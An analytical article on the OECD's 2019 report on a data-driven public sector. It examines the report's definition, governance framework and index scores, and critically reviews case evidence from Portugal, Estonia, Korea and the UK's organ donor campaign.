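# The OECD report "The Path to Becoming a Data-Driven Public Sector" (2019)

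## The report and its definition of a data-driven public sector

*The Path to Becoming a Data-Driven Public Sector* (2019) is a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on how governments should manage and use data. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris, with 36 member countries in 2019 and 38 today. It gathers comparable statistics, reviews individual countries and drafts common standards, but it cannot make governments follow its advice on managing and using data.

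The report is part of the work of E-Leaders, the OECD's Working Party of Senior Digital Government Officials. The group started in 2008 and meets once a year, according to the New Zealand Government's *OECD E-Leaders* page. Delegates from 32 member countries attended the meeting the OECD held in October 2018, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) hosted another in November 2025.

OECD staff did most of the writing. Benjamin Welby co-ordinated the project and wrote the introduction and the chapter on public value. Jacob Arturo Rivera Perez wrote the chapter on data governance, and Lucia Chauvet wrote the one on public trust. In the acknowledgements, Welby and his colleagues thank E-Leaders' thematic group on data, which the Netherlands led with input from 16 other countries and the European Commission.

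The Public Governance Committee, which oversees the OECD's work on public administration, approved the text on 15 November 2019. The report is only official advice, which ranks below an OECD Recommendation. The OECD's Council adopts Recommendations, countries formally adhere to them, and the OECD later checks what those countries have done to implement them. In the introduction, the OECD suggested that the report's conclusions could form the basis of a new Recommendation. A later OECD review of its standards on digital government listed two newer legal instruments, on access to and sharing of data and on digital identity, but not the proposed Recommendation (OECD, 2024).

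### Where the report came from

The report's starting point was the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Digital Government Strategies* (2014), which the Council adopted in July 2014. It was the first international legal instrument on digital government. A task force of 13 countries had drafted it within the network that later became E-Leaders. By 2019, all 36 OECD members and ten other countries had adhered to it.

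The third of the 12 principles in the OECD's 2014 Recommendation on Digital Government Strategies is that governments should create a "data-driven culture", a term the drafters used fairly narrowly. They wanted frameworks to help people find and reuse official data, chiefly to make government more open and involve the public in policy making. They also wanted governments to weigh the speed of publication against the trustworthiness of the data and the risk of misuse. They barely addressed how ministries should organise the data their own staff use every day.

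In the working paper *A data-driven public sector*, van Ooijen, Ubaldi and Welby (2019) credited the open data movement with persuading governments that data have value, but argued that governments also had to put data at the centre of policy making, service delivery and the running of their organisations. Ubaldi later supervised the 2019 report, and Welby co-ordinated it. The report kept the paper's account of the phases that data pass through in government and widened its three uses of data. For instance, "performance management" became "evaluation and monitoring", which also includes auditing decisions and measuring the effects of policy.

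The report's governance model has a separate origin. OECD staff had already used earlier versions in reviews of Norway, Sweden, Peru and Argentina, and had revised the model several times by November 2019.

### From e-government to digital government

These ideas rest on a distinction between two ways of using technology in government. In e-government, an administration puts an existing paper procedure on a computer to save time or money. In digital government, it starts from what the user needs and redesigns or abolishes the procedure, with technology in a supporting role. *The state of Open Government Data in OECD countries* (Welby, 2019), a set of slides from the month the report was approved, places a third stage before both, a closed and inward-looking analogue government.

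A Portuguese case from the report illustrates the contrast. Portugal offered poorer households a discount on their energy bills, but many did not know they had to apply for it. Portugal arranged for the tax system, the social security system, the energy directorate and the energy companies to exchange data, so that eligible households received the discount without applying. An e-government reform would instead have put the application form online.

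The OECD breaks digital government down into six dimensions, and the data-driven public sector is one of them. The other five are:

- open by default: government shares information and works with outsiders unless there is reason not to
- government as a platform: public servants get common tools and support for building services, and can build them with citizens, businesses and others
- digital by design: government rethinks its processes and culture when it digitalises, instead of adding technology at the end
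- user-driven: the needs of the public, and not officials' assumptions about them, shape services
- proactive: government anticipates needs and responds quickly, ideally before anyone has to ask.

Proactive government depends on the other five dimensions, and its need for data is the most obvious, since an office cannot offer people a benefit they haven't requested unless it can identify them. This is in some tension with the 2014 Recommendation, which was meant to move away from governments anticipating citizens' needs and towards citizens determining those needs themselves. The Portuguese discount is an example of the older approach, and it seems to have served people well. The OECD kept both ideas in its list, as "user-driven" and "proactive", without settling which should take priority when they conflict.

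The six dimensions later became the basis of the Digital Government Index, the OECD's periodic scoring of countries.

### The definition

A truly data-driven public sector, in the OECD's definition, has five characteristics:

1. It treats data as a key strategic asset, works out what the data are worth and measures their impact.
2. It makes active efforts to remove barriers to managing, sharing and reusing data.
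3. It uses data to change how it designs, delivers and monitors policies and services.
4. It values open publication of data, and also the use of data within and between public bodies.
5. It understands citizens' rights over data, which cover ethical behaviour, transparency about use, privacy and security.

The five points describe an administration that looks after its data, lets the right people use them and respects the citizens the data concern. The points do not require numbers or algorithms to make decisions, although the term "data-driven" can suggest this. An office could meet all five without using predictive models.

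As a test, though, the definition is loose. Several of its verbs ("recognises", "values", "understands") describe attitudes, which any government can profess in a strategy document. The practical requirements are more demanding, and the hardest is the one in the opening point that a government define the value of its data. In the chapter on public value, the OECD concedes that in 2019 neither the public nor the private sector had a definitive model for measuring that value.

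The fifth point, on citizens' rights, is also less firmly part of the definition than it appears. The OECD leaves it out of the executive summary, which lists only four points and is as far as many busy officials will read. This may just be careless editing, since the same summary later includes trust and privacy as one of three areas for discussion. But under the four-point definition, a public sector could meet every criterion while ignoring the rights of the people in its databases.

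### Open data as part of a larger policy

Open government data are data, such as maps or spending records, that a government publishes for anyone to reuse. For about a decade before the report, they got more attention than any other part of data policy. In 2019 the OECD argued that open data "should no longer be treated as an isolated policy". In this view, a government should manage all its data well, and whether to publish a given dataset is one of many decisions involved.

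The governance chapter gives practical reasons for treating open data and government's internal use of data together. The OECD found that some governments built catalogues of their data so that outsiders could find it, but failed to see that the same catalogues would make their own staff more productive. Others built good registers early on to improve efficiency, but lagged far behind in opening data up because they thought of it as something for internal use. Opening data to the public can also help government itself, as it did in Luxembourg, where public bodies used to charge one another for maps, aerial images and address registers. After the government opened many datasets to everyone, their main users were other public bodies.

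The OECD still scores open data separately. It published the 2019 edition of its open data index, OURdata, on 14 November, one day before the committee approved a report that called for an end to separate treatment. The OECD (2026) presented its latest digital government and open data results in one paper, but still as two indices. A government can have a single data policy and be scored on both, but the separate index gives it a specific incentive to publish data, whereas the use of data inside government is only one part of the broader index.

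### The twelve facets

The definition describes the destination. For the work of getting there, the OECD set out a framework with three areas and 12 facets.

| Area | Facet | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Leadership and vision | Strategic direction for data across the public sector |
| Data governance | Coherent implementation | A consistent approach across government and inside each organisation |
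| Data governance | Rules | Laws, guidelines and standards on data |
| Data governance | Data infrastructure | The means of publishing, sharing and reusing data |
| Data governance | Data architecture | Common standards and meanings, and interoperability: the ability of separate systems to exchange data and interpret them in the same way |
| Public value | Anticipation and planning | Designing policy and forecasting needs |
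| Public value | Delivery | Carrying out policy, running services and responding to change |
| Public value | Evaluation and monitoring | Measuring impact, auditing decisions and tracking performance |
| Public trust | Ethics | A framework to guide officials' decisions and behaviour |
| Public trust | Privacy and consent | Protection of personal data, and ways for citizens to grant or revoke permission |
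| Public trust | Transparency | Openness about how government uses data |
| Public trust | Security | Protection against digital risks without blocking better services |

Governance provides the conditions for using data, the public value facets are the uses, and the trust facets are meant to keep citizens willing to let government hold their data. The list of 12 has five facets for governance, but Rivera Perez's full model, which arranges governance in layers, has a sixth group for joining up the phases that data pass through.

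The OECD gives the facets no weights, pass marks or order in which to tackle them. It presents the framework as a tool for assessment, says that it is not a "one-size-fits-all prescriptive model", and had already used it in a review of Panama. This flexibility is sensible because countries organise their administrations so differently, but it means that two assessors could apply the same 12 headings to the same ministry and disagree about how far it has progressed.

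### What the evidence can support

The nearest thing to a dataset behind the report is a comparative study of six countries: Denmark, Ireland, Korea, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Their governments gave the OECD information about their own practice, and the chapter on public value leans on it heavily. The governance chapter draws on a wider range of countries through OECD surveys, country reviews and research by OECD staff. Governments supplied further examples directly. Two case studies accompany the main text, one on public sector integrity and one on managing the government's workforce. (The executive summary mentions a third, on budgeting, but the library record of the published volume lists only two.)

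This sort of material is useful for showing that something can be done, and how. If Korea and Portugal legally require public bodies to share data, while British bodies mostly share on request, other governments can see that they have a choice and what each option looks like in practice. The material can't show how common either arrangement is, because the six countries are all OECD members, five are European, and all chose to take part. Denmark, Portugal and the United Kingdom also contributed to the thematic group whose work the report builds on, so half of the countries describing their practice had some part in deciding what good practice was.

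Self-reporting makes gaps in the answers hard to interpret. When the OECD looked for policies that encourage the use of data to engage the public, only Denmark and Sweden could give concrete examples. It concluded that Korea, Ireland, Portugal and the United Kingdom "have not made this a priority". That may be true, but the official who answered may not have known of an initiative in another ministry, or may have read the question more narrowly than the OECD intended. The same chapter describes a Korean competition that funds new analyses of public problems, and a British programme in which the land registry and the mapping agency help members of the public turn ideas about location data into businesses. Neither is quite what the OECD was asking about, but they make its conclusion seem a strong one to draw from a lack of examples.

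The success stories also need careful reading. Portugal itself supplied the information about its energy discount. That does not make the information wrong, and a government should know how many households receive a discount. Selection is a larger concern, because the OECD describes its model as a collection of best practices from around the world, and successful projects alone cannot show whether failed ones had the same features. Strong leadership and shared standards may well explain why the good projects worked. Testing this would require studying failed projects as well, or comparing similar agencies with and without these features, and few of the cases include such a comparison.

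The OECD called the report "aspirational" and stated that no country had yet taken a holistic approach to the subject. This left a gap in the evidence for its central argument, that combining efforts across all three areas is what makes a public sector data-driven. The cases could support individual facets, or a few of them working together, but no country had the full combination, so its effects had not been observed. The OECD has since reported, in *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance*, that all its member countries now have data strategies, though putting them into effect and measuring the results still lag.

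## Data governance and how far countries have put it in place

Data governance covers the leadership, skills, rules, processes and technical systems by which a government controls, shares and protects its data. The other two areas of the OECD's framework depend on it, since officials can't use data they can't find, and data that nobody is responsible for are hard to protect. The report's second chapter, *Data governance in the public sector*, sorts these elements into three layers. The OECD adapted them from data management handbooks, which commonly separate strategic, tactical and operational decisions, and it calls the operational layer "delivery".

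The strategic layer covers what a government wants from its data and who is responsible for the results. The tactical layer consists of the people and the laws, and the delivery layer is the daily work of collecting, storing and exchanging data. The three layers contain six groups of instruments.

| Layer | Group | Example of an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Leadership and vision | New Zealand's Government Chief Data Steward, a post held by the head of the national statistics office, which publishes a progress dashboard every quarter |
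| Tactical | Capacity for coherent implementation | The chief data officer that US law requires in every federal agency, who may not be a political appointee |
| Tactical | Laws and rules | Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which removed legal barriers to sharing data for fuel poverty payments |
| Delivery | Integration of the data value cycle | Argentina's "data as a service" approach, in which public bodies produce data in a form that others can reuse |
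| Delivery | Data infrastructure | Italy's National Digital Data Platform, on which public bodies can share and analyse large volumes of raw data |
| Delivery | Data architecture | The Open Contracting Data Standard, a common format for publishing data on each phase of a public contract |

The groups overlap. For example, France's General Reference Framework for Interoperability recommends data formats and ways to agree on the meaning of shared terms. It could also fit under architecture, but the OECD discusses it under laws and rules, as a form of soft law.

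The report's list of 12 facets leaves out one group, the integration of the data value cycle, meaning the phases data pass through from collection to reuse. Unlike appointing a chief data officer or building a platform, which fall under other groups, integrating these phases mostly means understanding how a decision in one phase affects the next. For example, data on issues that mainly affect women are often poor or missing, so policies designed with those data have the same gaps. The British government built a portal for gender data to reduce this bias during collection.

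### Why governance is more than an IT task

The OECD found in 2019 that policy makers in most countries misunderstood data leadership and left data governance to the IT department. Some governments concentrated on technical products, such as data standards and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one computer system request data from another. They paid less attention to the leadership, laws and working habits that would make these products useful. Korea had tried to avoid this by splitting the work. Under a 2013 law, one officer in each organisation carries out the national open data policy, while a separate data manager looks after standards, quality and publication.

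Denmark offers the best evidence for the OECD's argument. By 2010 it had several base registries, which are authoritative records of core facts that all public bodies can reuse, and laws to support them. Few public bodies used them because the registries did not meet users' needs. According to *The application of data in the public sector to generate public value*, the report's third chapter, the government responded with a three-year programme in which it revised the legal framework, rethought data governance across the public sector and worked with partners outside government to identify valuable data. Danish authorities now maintain what they call "basic data" on people, businesses, properties, buildings and addresses. Public bodies reuse this data, and businesses can use much of it free of charge.

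The Danish case is close to a before-and-after comparison, which few of the report's cases offer. It shows that registries and a legal mandate were not enough by themselves, but not which of the later changes made the difference, because Denmark made them together. There is also little evidence that the programme succeeded. The OECD cites a Danish document from 2012 for the programme's benefits, but its governance chapter dates the programme to 2013, so the document can only describe what the programme was meant to achieve.

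A technical tool with one clear purpose can work before the rest of the data governance model is in place, as happened in Argentina. The justice ministry built a tool that lets courts and prosecutors request personal data from registers connected to a national exchange platform. It sped up access to data in judicial investigations, even though the OECD judged that Argentina still needed to formalise its data governance at the strategic level. The OECD claimed that extending the tool to anti-corruption work would require stronger governance, since many more bodies would have to agree on rules and definitions.

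Later figures suggest that governments struggle with this step. In its 2025 survey, the OECD found that 30 of 36 member countries had a system for exchanging data across government, but in seven of the 30 it reached no more than half of central government bodies. The OECD's explanations include weak incentives, conflicting regulations and public bodies' fear of losing their role through integration.

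### The three layers in one programme

The OECD explicitly applies all three layers of data governance to one case, the Dutch programme Standard Business Reporting. Companies have to report financial information to public authorities and banks, which takes more work if each recipient has its own forms and definitions. The programme gives companies a common way to report.

At the strategic layer, a steering committee within the public sector sets the programme's goals and work plan. A council decides the course of action, with advice from government and business. At the tactical layer, a co-ordinator keeps implementation consistent, and a separate platform lets public and private participants monitor progress and give advice.

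The delivery layer includes the part of the programme that companies use. The Dutch government maintains a taxonomy that gives each reported item a standard definition, and the programme has set common reporting processes around it. Logius, the government's digital service agency, provides technical support. If "turnover" means the same thing to every recipient, a company's accounting software can in principle prepare the figure once and use it in several reports.

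The dictionary is also a reason the programme needs its upper layers, because it works only as long as its users accept the definitions. If a bank and a public authority want different definitions, somebody has to decide between them, and a software engineer has no authority to do that.

The case is weaker as evidence of results. The OECD says that the programme reduced the burden on businesses but gives no figure, and its sources are the programme itself and the Dutch interior ministry. The OECD also names no law or regulation in its account of the tactical layer, so the example covers all three layers but not all six groups.

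### Sharing data across borders

Estonia's data exchange system, X-Road, has connected the registers of public bodies since 2001. Each body keeps its own data, and others can request and receive it securely in real time. Estonian law requires public bodies to use the system when they exchange data, which prevents rival systems from multiplying. Since 2018 Estonia has called its own system X-tee and kept the name X-Road for the underlying technology, which it now develops with Finland.

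Estonia and Finland agreed in 2013 on a common agenda for digital services in areas such as tax, health and education, and Finland then introduced the Estonian technology. In 2017 they agreed to create the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions to jointly manage the technology's development. They connected their national systems in February 2018. The OECD attributes the success to the agreement and the joint institute as well as the software.

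That seems right, but this was a favourable case because Estonia and Finland both belong to the European Union, share its data protection rules and use the same exchange technology. Iceland, Japan, Kyrgyzstan and the Faroe Islands have also adopted the X-Road model, but that alone does not let them exchange data with a neighbour. The OECD wrote in 2026 that governments also need compatible laws, recognition of each other's systems and clear rules on liability. Its only estimate of benefits, in *Digital governments at a turning point* (2026), is that X-tee saves Estonians 844 years of working time annually. This estimate covers the whole Estonian system and does not separate out the link with Finland.

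### The warning about overprotection

In 2019, the OECD supported stronger data protection but worried about its side effects. It credited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, with underlining the need for common rules when data cross borders. It also warned that "overprotection" can make data sharing less valuable, for instance in cross-border services. The OECD attributed this partly to people misunderstanding the rules, after which policy drifts from openness by default to "open if possible, protected if needed". It added that efforts to prevent misuse and secure citizens' control over their data can also lead to overprotection, which may harm public services and evidence-based policy.

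This is open to a serious objection on data protection grounds. People give their data to a tax office or a hospital for a particular purpose, and often they have no choice. A legal barrier to sharing that data with another office may be what the legislature intended, and the GDPR restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. Judging protection excessive requires a view of the right amount, which the OECD does not give. It also gives no example, in the governance chapter or the conclusions, of a service that failed because of overprotection, and it does not explain how to tell a misread rule from one that officials merely find inconvenient.

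The nearest case is the British law on fuel poverty payments. Legal barriers had obstructed a useful service, but Parliament removed them by statute for a stated purpose. A defender of strict data protection could easily accept that outcome.

The OECD argues that governments must balance the free flow of valuable data against the protection of sensitive and personal data, using suitable rules and secure technology. This principle settles very little, but some of the instruments in the governance chapter are more helpful because they specify who decides on access. For example, a planned Brazilian decree distinguished between data open to every public body, data restricted to a few, and protected data, for which the body holding the data sets the conditions. Another option is a data trust, a legal structure in which independent trustees decide on access in the interests of its beneficiaries.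 The British government and the Open Data Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, supported three data trust pilots, on illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in the London borough of Greenwich.

By 2026 the OECD had a stronger example in Finland, where the law requires public bodies to use Suomi.fi, the country's version of the exchange system. Its safeguards include telling people what type of data is shared and why. The OECD concluded that compulsory infrastructure and people's rights over their data complement each other. The Finnish case supports this conclusion with respect to how data is exchanged. But requiring public bodies to use one secure system does not settle which data they should exchange, which was the harder part of the objection.

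### Whether public bodies must share

For the third chapter, the OECD asked six governments whether they had an explicit formal requirement for public institutions to share the data they produce with one another. Korea and Portugal had put one into law. Korea's Electronic Government Act requires public bodies to share relevant data routinely so that they don't collect the same data twice. Portuguese law applies the once-only principle, under which people give the same information to government only once. Portuguese institutions exchange the data through a national platform, and a 2015 government resolution extended the arrangement to private suppliers.

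Denmark and Sweden made only selected datasets available to all public institutions. Swedish legislation from 1998 specifies what information public bodies must share and in what circumstances. Irish institutions made data-sharing agreements case by case, although the government was working on a more formal legal basis. The United Kingdom had no formal duty to share data, and the OECD inferred that British bodies did so only in response to individual requests.

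A duty to share data is of limited use when officials do not know what data exist. Only Korea and the United Kingdom had a single inventory of government data, and the United Kingdom did not require anyone to share the data in its inventory. Portugal required sharing but had no single inventory. Its work on base registries partly made up for this, since officials at least knew where to find the most widely needed facts.

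The OECD clearly preferred the more systematic arrangements, with good reason, since under case-by-case agreements each new service has to negotiate for its data again. But the British reform of fuel poverty payments, which permitted data sharing for a specific use, served much the same purpose as Portugal's automatic energy discount. The comparison gives no figures on how much data public bodies exchanged in any of the six countries, so it can't show how much difference a legal duty made.

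### Scores since 2019

The Digital Government Index gives a rough picture of what has happened since. Each of its six dimensions is scored from 0 to 1 and counts equally towards the total. The data-driven dimension covers a government's capacity to manage, share and reuse data across four stages of policy: strategy, policy levers such as laws and standards, implementation, and monitoring. Officials answer a survey about central government and provide evidence. OECD staff then check the answers, and each country approves the final version. The index measures policies and arrangements, not how many services are digital or how many people use them.

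The first edition of the index, the OECD's *Digital Government Index* (2020), reported results for 2019 and already had a data-driven dimension. The 2023 and 2025 editions share a method, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026), and the OECD compares only these two. Comparing the 2019 scores with the later ones is therefore not a safe way to identify a trend.

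The average score for the data-driven dimension rose from 0.63 in 2023 to 0.74 in 2025, the largest gain of the six dimensions. Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland have scores only in the 2025 edition, but leaving them out does not change that year's average. The 2025 scores cover the period up to the end of 2024.

The gains came from strategy (0.71 to 0.80), policy levers (0.62 to 0.74) and implementation (0.65 to 0.78). Monitoring barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.45. The OECD found that more governments required inventories of their data, but fewer checked whether the inventories were accurate and complete. The 2025 survey shows a similar pattern in standards, with 33 of 36 countries having standards for describing datasets but only 23 having standards for assessing data quality. The survey also found that 34 of 36 countries had a strategy, although the OECD's key messages say all its members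 have one.

The 2025 scores look odd beside the 2019 answers on sharing.

| Country | Requirement to share data, 2019 | Single data inventory, 2019 | Data-driven score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Legal duty | Yes | 1.00 |
| United Kingdom | No formal duty | Yes | 0.92 |
| Sweden | Selected datasets | No, and none planned | 0.87 |
| Denmark | Selected datasets | Planned | 0.83 |
| Ireland | Case-by-case agreements | Planned | 0.77 |
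| Portugal | Legal duty | Planned | 0.76 |

The two countries with a general legal duty are at the top and the bottom, and the one without any formal duty comes second. This may be partly because Britain changed. It scored only 0.60 in the 2023 edition, while Ireland's score fell from 0.86 to 0.77. The dimension also rests on 22 questions, so a sharing duty can account for only a little of the score. Six countries are too few to conclude that such duties don't matter, but the scores are no evidence that a duty separates the leaders from the rest.

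The OECD awards points according to its own conceptual frameworks, including the 2019 report, so a high score means that a government has done much of what the OECD recommends. A more basic limit of the index is therefore that it doesn't measure whether following this advice leads to better services. The OECD's statistical tests don't measure this either. They show that the answers within each dimension are consistent with one another and that most countries' total scores are not very sensitive to the weights.

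### The Recommendation that did not follow

The OECD still does not seem to have adopted the new Recommendation that the report proposed. The foreword to its 2026 *Digital Government Outlook* lists the Recommendations that guide members' work on digital government, and none is devoted to the data-driven public sector. The only one that the OECD's 2024 review had not already listed concerns human-centred administrative services.

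The 2021 Recommendation on Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data comes closest. It aims to maximise the benefits of data while protecting the rights and legitimate interests of people and organisations, and it has three pillars:

- trust: governments should involve those affected, take a whole-of-government approach, be transparent and govern data responsibly in every phase
- investment and incentives: governments should create sustainable conditions for providing and sharing data
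- effective and responsible use: governments should enable trusted flows across borders, make data easier to find and combine, and build the skills to use them.

The Recommendation repeats much of the 2019 governance model, including its coverage of cross-border data flows. But it deals mainly with making data available on acceptable terms, and less with how a ministry should organise itself to plan, deliver and evaluate policy with the data, which was the larger aim of the 2019 report.

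In 2026 the OECD published a summary of the Recommendation next to a restatement of what makes a public sector "truly data-driven". The restatement has four points and again omits the fifth point of the 2019 definition, on citizens' rights over data. Readers would have to combine the two texts to recover the original idea.

Without a dedicated Recommendation, countries have made no formal commitment to the 2019 model as a whole, so the OECD cannot review them against one. The index provides some of this review, but only for governments that supply data, and the 2025 edition has no scores for Germany or the United States.

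## Public value and how governments use data to create it

The Digital Government Index scores governments on their arrangements for data. The point of those arrangements is what officials can then do with the data, which is the subject of the report's third chapter. The OECD builds the chapter around the government data value cycle, in which data pass through four phases:

1. Collecting and generating: a public body obtains data from forms, sensors, contracts, suppliers or datasets that others have published.
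2. Storing, securing and processing: it checks the data for quality and bias, cleans them and catalogues them.
3. Sharing, curating and publishing: it gives other public bodies or the public access.
4. Using and reusing: officials or outsiders apply the data to a decision, a service or a product.

The phases form a cycle because decisions made with data tend to produce more data, or a need for different data. In San Francisco, the heads of foster care, juvenile probation and mental health worked with the city's attorney to share limited case information. The linked records showed that 2,000 people used half of the resources, and that most of their families lived close together. The city moved services into community centres in those neighbourhoods, then used the linked records to look for opportunities to intervene earlier.

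The OECD holds that new public value arises only in the last two phases. Careful collection and storage can preserve value, chiefly people's trust, but a register that nobody consults has no effect outside the office that keeps it. This is a useful correction to open data policies, which have sometimes measured success by the number of datasets published.

It is hard to separate the phases that create value from those that don't, though. The OECD also writes that data have value only when someone uses them, which would exclude publication and leave only the fourth phase. And under the once-only principle, people save time when data are collected, because forms get shorter or disappear. That saving could be attributed to the data sharing that makes it possible, but then the division between phases is mostly a matter of where benefits are counted. The division could still affect budgets, because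 a finance ministry that took it literally would have a reason to cut funding for the first two phases, and the OECD warns that poor data and unreliable access undermine everything that comes later.

### What data are worth to their owner

Governments like to call their data an asset. The OECD takes three tests of an asset from accounting textbooks:

- It offers future benefits, through use or sale.
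- The organisation controls it, and so can benefit from it and deny or regulate other people's access.
- It results from something the organisation did earlier, such as collecting or buying it.

The OECD concludes that data meet the definition, but it is doubtful that they pass the test of control. Open data, which governments have been keenest to call valuable, fit worst, because a government that publishes a dataset for anyone to reuse gives up its power to deny access. The law also limits what a public body may do with personal data.

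Passing the tests does not show how much data are worth, so the OECD turns to seven "laws" of information that Moody and Walsh proposed in 1999, which describe how information differs from assets such as buildings or vehicles. Many people can share information without any of them having less of it, so each new user adds to its total value. Its value also rises with use, while unused data are a liability because storage and security still cost money. More data are not necessarily better, since managing them takes up limited staff and money.

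These laws indicate when value rises or falls, but not by how much. The OECD suggests going through the cycle phase by phase, recording what it costs to obtain and maintain the data, then who uses them, where and how often. This is practical, and most organisations would learn something from it. But counting uses gives a lookup that fills in an address the same weight as one that stops a fraudulent payment.

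### What data are worth to the public

Public value is what an organisation contributes to society. The management scholar Mark Moore developed the concept to give public managers an equivalent of shareholder value. He stressed the services an agency delivers, the social outcomes it achieves, and the trust and legitimacy it maintains. Meynhardt later located public value in shared experience, specifically the quality of the relationship between the individual and society. Talbot defined it as what citizens believe they have gained, so on his view a government cannot declare that it has created public value.

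The OECD treats Moore's and Talbot's accounts as complementary, but they differ on proactive services, which the OECD particularly favours. If public bodies share data so that someone does not have to apply for a service, that person may never find out that they did. Moore could still count the service as value delivered, but Talbot would see little value in it until people noticed it. Talbot's account therefore gives governments a reason to explain what they have done, and perhaps also to prefer visible projects to useful ones.

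The OECD lists several possible measures of public value without choosing between the theories. These measures include growth in gross domestic product (GDP), government efficiency, social value, well-being and public participation.

GDP is the most familiar measure of the value of open data, and the estimated gains are modest. A 2015 Canadian study put the economic effect of opening the country's geospatial data, such as maps, at CAD 695 million, or 0.04% of GDP. The OECD concluded that the financial benefits "perhaps remain somewhat elusive". A British study of open map data found productivity gains of only GBP 8.1 million to GBP 18.2 million.

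Part of the problem is that GDP mostly counts things people pay for, and open data are free. GDP does not include an hour that someone saves on a form unless they spend it on paid work. The Canadian figure also covers only one type of data, and it would be more relevant to compare it with the cost of opening that data, which the OECD does not give. The chapter includes much larger numbers elsewhere, such as McKinsey's EUR 250 billion a year for the European public sector, but that is a 2011 estimate of potential efficiency gains, and nobody had measured savings on that scale.

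The British Treasury's *Green Book*, its guidance on appraising public spending, asks officials to list the benefits they can express in money, then those they can count but not price, and then those they can only describe. The OECD recommends this approach, which suits data projects well because many of their benefits fall into the second and third groups.

### Planning: hospital beds in Australia

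The first of the framework's three uses of data is anticipation and planning, which includes forecasting and foresight. In forecasting, officials use existing trends to predict the most likely outcome, while in foresight they explore several plausible futures without trying to predict which will happen.

The main forecasting example comes from Australia, where hospitals aim to treat emergency patients within four hours but overcrowding makes this difficult. The national science agency, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation, built a tool that uses a hospital's past records to predict how many patients will arrive, how urgent their cases will be, which specialties they will need, and how many the hospital will admit and discharge. Thirty hospitals were using the tool, and it forecast demand for beds with 90% accuracy. The OECD says a national rollout would save AUD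 23 million a year.

The 90% accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a definition of accuracy, a forecasting period and a simpler method for comparison. Demand for beds follows weekly and seasonal patterns, so last year's average for the same weekday might also predict it quite well. A good forecast also does not necessarily shorten waits. The OECD gives no waiting times from before and after the hospitals adopted the tool, and the saving is a projection.

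### Delivery: Portugal's energy discount

The evidence is better for Portugal's Social Energy Tariff, an automatic energy discount. Many eligible households had not known they needed to apply, and giving them the discount without an application meant combining records that no single body held. The tax and social security systems had information about people's circumstances, while the energy companies had the customer accounts. They exchanged the data with one another and with the energy directorate through the national Interoperability Platform for the Public Administration.

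The number of recipients rose nearly fivefold, from 154,648 to 726,795. The OECD rounds the increase of 572,147 to 600,000 and refers to "people" in the heading but "households" in the text. It also equates the new total with 7% of the population. Portugal has a little over ten million inhabitants, so that percentage is right only if each recipient is one person. If the recipients are households, the discount reached a considerably larger share of the population.

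Automation probably explains most of the increase, because the jump is so large and the government had identified the obstacle beforehand. But the OECD doesn't give dates for the two figures or say whether the eligibility rules changed between them. A count of recipients also can't show how many eligible people the system still missed, for instance because someone else's name was on the energy contract.

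### Evaluation: inspections in Korea

One success in the evaluation part of the chapter is a model that analysts developed through a Korean data competition to identify the businesses most likely to present a risk. Within 12 months of its introduction, the share of inspected workplaces that were violating the Labour Standards Act had risen from 40.9% to 77.7%. New York's Department of Buildings had a similar result after it pooled data with 19 other city agencies. The share of inspections in which its inspectors found high-risk conditions rose from 13% to over 70%.

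These are real gains in the use of inspectors' time, but they aren't evidence that employers became more law-abiding or buildings safer, because the change was in where inspectors went. If inspectors visit only the businesses that a model ranks as risky, they also stop learning about violations elsewhere and can't tell which ones the model misses. Sending inspectors to some addresses at random would help to reveal them.

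Both cases are closer to planning than to evaluation, since the models select targets for future visits. A Japanese trial is a better example of evaluation. Researchers randomly divided dementia patients in nursing facilities into two groups and gave one group services based on connected devices. Symptoms disappeared within four months in 74% of that group and 34% of the control group. Random assignment is a much stronger design than a before-and-after comparison, but the OECD doesn't give the size of the groups or explain how symptoms were defined. Both details matter because dementia normally gets worse, so recovery in a third of the patients who received no new treatment is surprising.

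### The 350,000 organ donors

Under the heading "350 000 more organ donors, from just one link", the chapter describes how the British government tried to get more people to join the National Health Service register of organ donors. It tested eight versions of a page that drivers saw after renewing their vehicle tax online, each with a link to the register. The OECD reports that one version did better than the original wording and that, over a year, "this led to" 350,000 more donors. Most readers would take that figure as the effect of the better wording.

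The OECD cites the original trial report, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Applying Behavioural Insights to Organ Donation*, which does not contain the figure. The five-week trial covered 1,085,322 visitors, whom the website assigned to the eight versions. The control page only asked visitors to join the register, and 2.3% did. The most successful version asked whether they would have a transplant if they needed one and, if so, asked them to help others. It registered 3.2% of those who saw it.

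The 350,000 figure comes from a later blog post, the Government Digital Service's *One link on GOV.UK* (2014), which gives it separately from the estimate for the wording.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,203 | Extra registrations with the best message, compared with the control page, during the trial | Behavioural Insights Team |
| About 96,000 | The same difference projected over a year, if every visitor saw the best message | Behavioural Insights Team |
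| Over 350,000 | Everyone who registered through the link between January 2013 and March 2014, whatever message they saw | Government Digital Service |

About one visitor in eight saw the best message, so its 1,203 extra registrations in five weeks would have been roughly 9,600 if everyone had seen it, or about 96,000 a year. The wording therefore accounted for a little over a quarter of the headline figure of 350,000. The rest may reflect the value of having a link at all, but nobody tested a page without one, so the number of people who would have registered by another route is unknown. People already on the register could also fill in the form again, so some registrations were not new donors.

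The OECD used the case to promote a culture of testing, and another result from the trial supports this better than the headline result does. One message, which told visitors that thousands of people who saw the page registered every day, raised registrations when it appeared alone. The Behavioural Insights Team had expected a photograph of a group of people to help, but the message with the photograph did worse than the control page.

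### Fraud and corruption control

The OECD offered its framework as a tool for further case studies in particular policy areas, and included two of its own as annexes. Welby, Rivera Perez and colleagues credit Gavin Ugale with the study on public sector integrity, with input from Michael Nest on fraud in social benefit programmes. It covers preventing fraud and corruption, which the OECD distinguishes from accountability through audit trails and published records. The OECD's sources for the study include a payroll audit in Western Australia that used data analytics, a dashboard of corruption allegations in Queensland, and a data-mining system for monitoring Brazil's public health service.

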